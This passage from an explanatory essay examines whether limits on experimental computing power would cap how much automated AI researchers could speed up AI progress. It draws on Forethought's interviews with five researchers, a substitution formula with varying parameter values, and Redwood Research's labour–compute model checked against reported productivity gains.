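Forethought's interviews with five AI company researchers are the most direct attempt to find out what would still hold research back if human working time didn't. Forethought asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much cognitive labour. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate processors.

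Each researcher estimated how much faster a past project would have gone and how soon the company would make several years' worth of normal progress. The table shows the answers converted to speed-ups.

| Researcher | Past project | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5–3 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly much more | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5–10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3–10 |

Forethought summarises the answers on overall progress as a speedup of 2 to 20 times. If labour 900 times as fast sped up some of the work and left the rest unchanged, an overall speedup of 2 times would mean that about half of the original elapsed time was unaffected, and a speedup of 20 times would mean that about 5% was. These are shares of the time it takes to develop AI, and they can't be calculated from a researcher's timesheet.

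Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One said experiments were already waiting for processors. The copies could run more small experiments, but some methods work only at large scale. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have helped GPT-1 or GPT-2. Coordination could also be a limit, because thousands of copies might spend much of their time reviewing each other's code.

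The researchers disagreed most about how much more research extra labour could get out of the same computing power. Their estimates of the speed-up from eliminating all bugs ranged from 5% to five times. Their estimates for running experiments at the smallest useful scale ranged from 5% to ten times. Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress, which makes their emphasis on computing power more notable.

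### Whether researchers would adapt

Faster coding can lengthen the wait for compute. If a cluster is busy 60% of the time and its users start submitting four times as many runs, they need 2.4 times its capacity. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that when engineers speed up, the strain falls on computing capacity. The researchers then have to queue, buy more processors or run fewer and smaller experiments.

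Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that they would adapt well enough to avoid a tight limit for some time. It uses a standard economic formula for the pace of progress Y, given computing power C and labour L, both set to 1 today:

Y = [½C^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. With C fixed at 1 and ρ = −1, the formula becomes 1/(½ + ½/L), which is the before-AI formula with a half share. Progress can then at most double. At ρ = −0.4, a value that fits an estimate for American manufacturing, the limit is about 6-fold. At −0.2 it is 32-fold, and at 0 there is no limit.

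Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Researchers could stop unpromising runs early, design more informative experiments, and work on improvements that need little computing, such as better software around an existing model. More efficient algorithms would also let them run more experiments on the same processors. A sceptic might object that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that these get more expensive as models grow. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world can afford has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

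That is a good reason to doubt a ceiling of 2, but it doesn't establish a value for ρ. For the interviewees' 900-fold increase in labour, the formula gives a speed-up of about 10 at ρ = −0.2 and about 5 at ρ = −0.4, both well within the range of their answers. The manufacturing estimates don't establish the value either, because they come from much smaller changes in labour.

For today's smaller gains, Redwood Research suggests that algorithmic progress grows roughly with labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. It also suggests that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. On this model, making researchers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by about 20%, and making them 2.5 times as fast speeds it up by about 44%. Misreading which week a time share describes would therefore more than double the estimated gain.

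Redwood's model can be roughly checked against Anthropic's progress, which METR estimates has doubled in speed. According to O'Shei, the company's staff informally report a twelvefold gain in researchers' productivity. Under the model, that gain would nearly triple progress, even with no extra computing power for experiments. The staff may have overestimated the gain, perhaps by counting tasks they would never have done by hand. Labour may also matter less than Redwood's central guess implies. An exponent on labour of 0.37 instead of 0.55 would reconcile the two figures, and Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.
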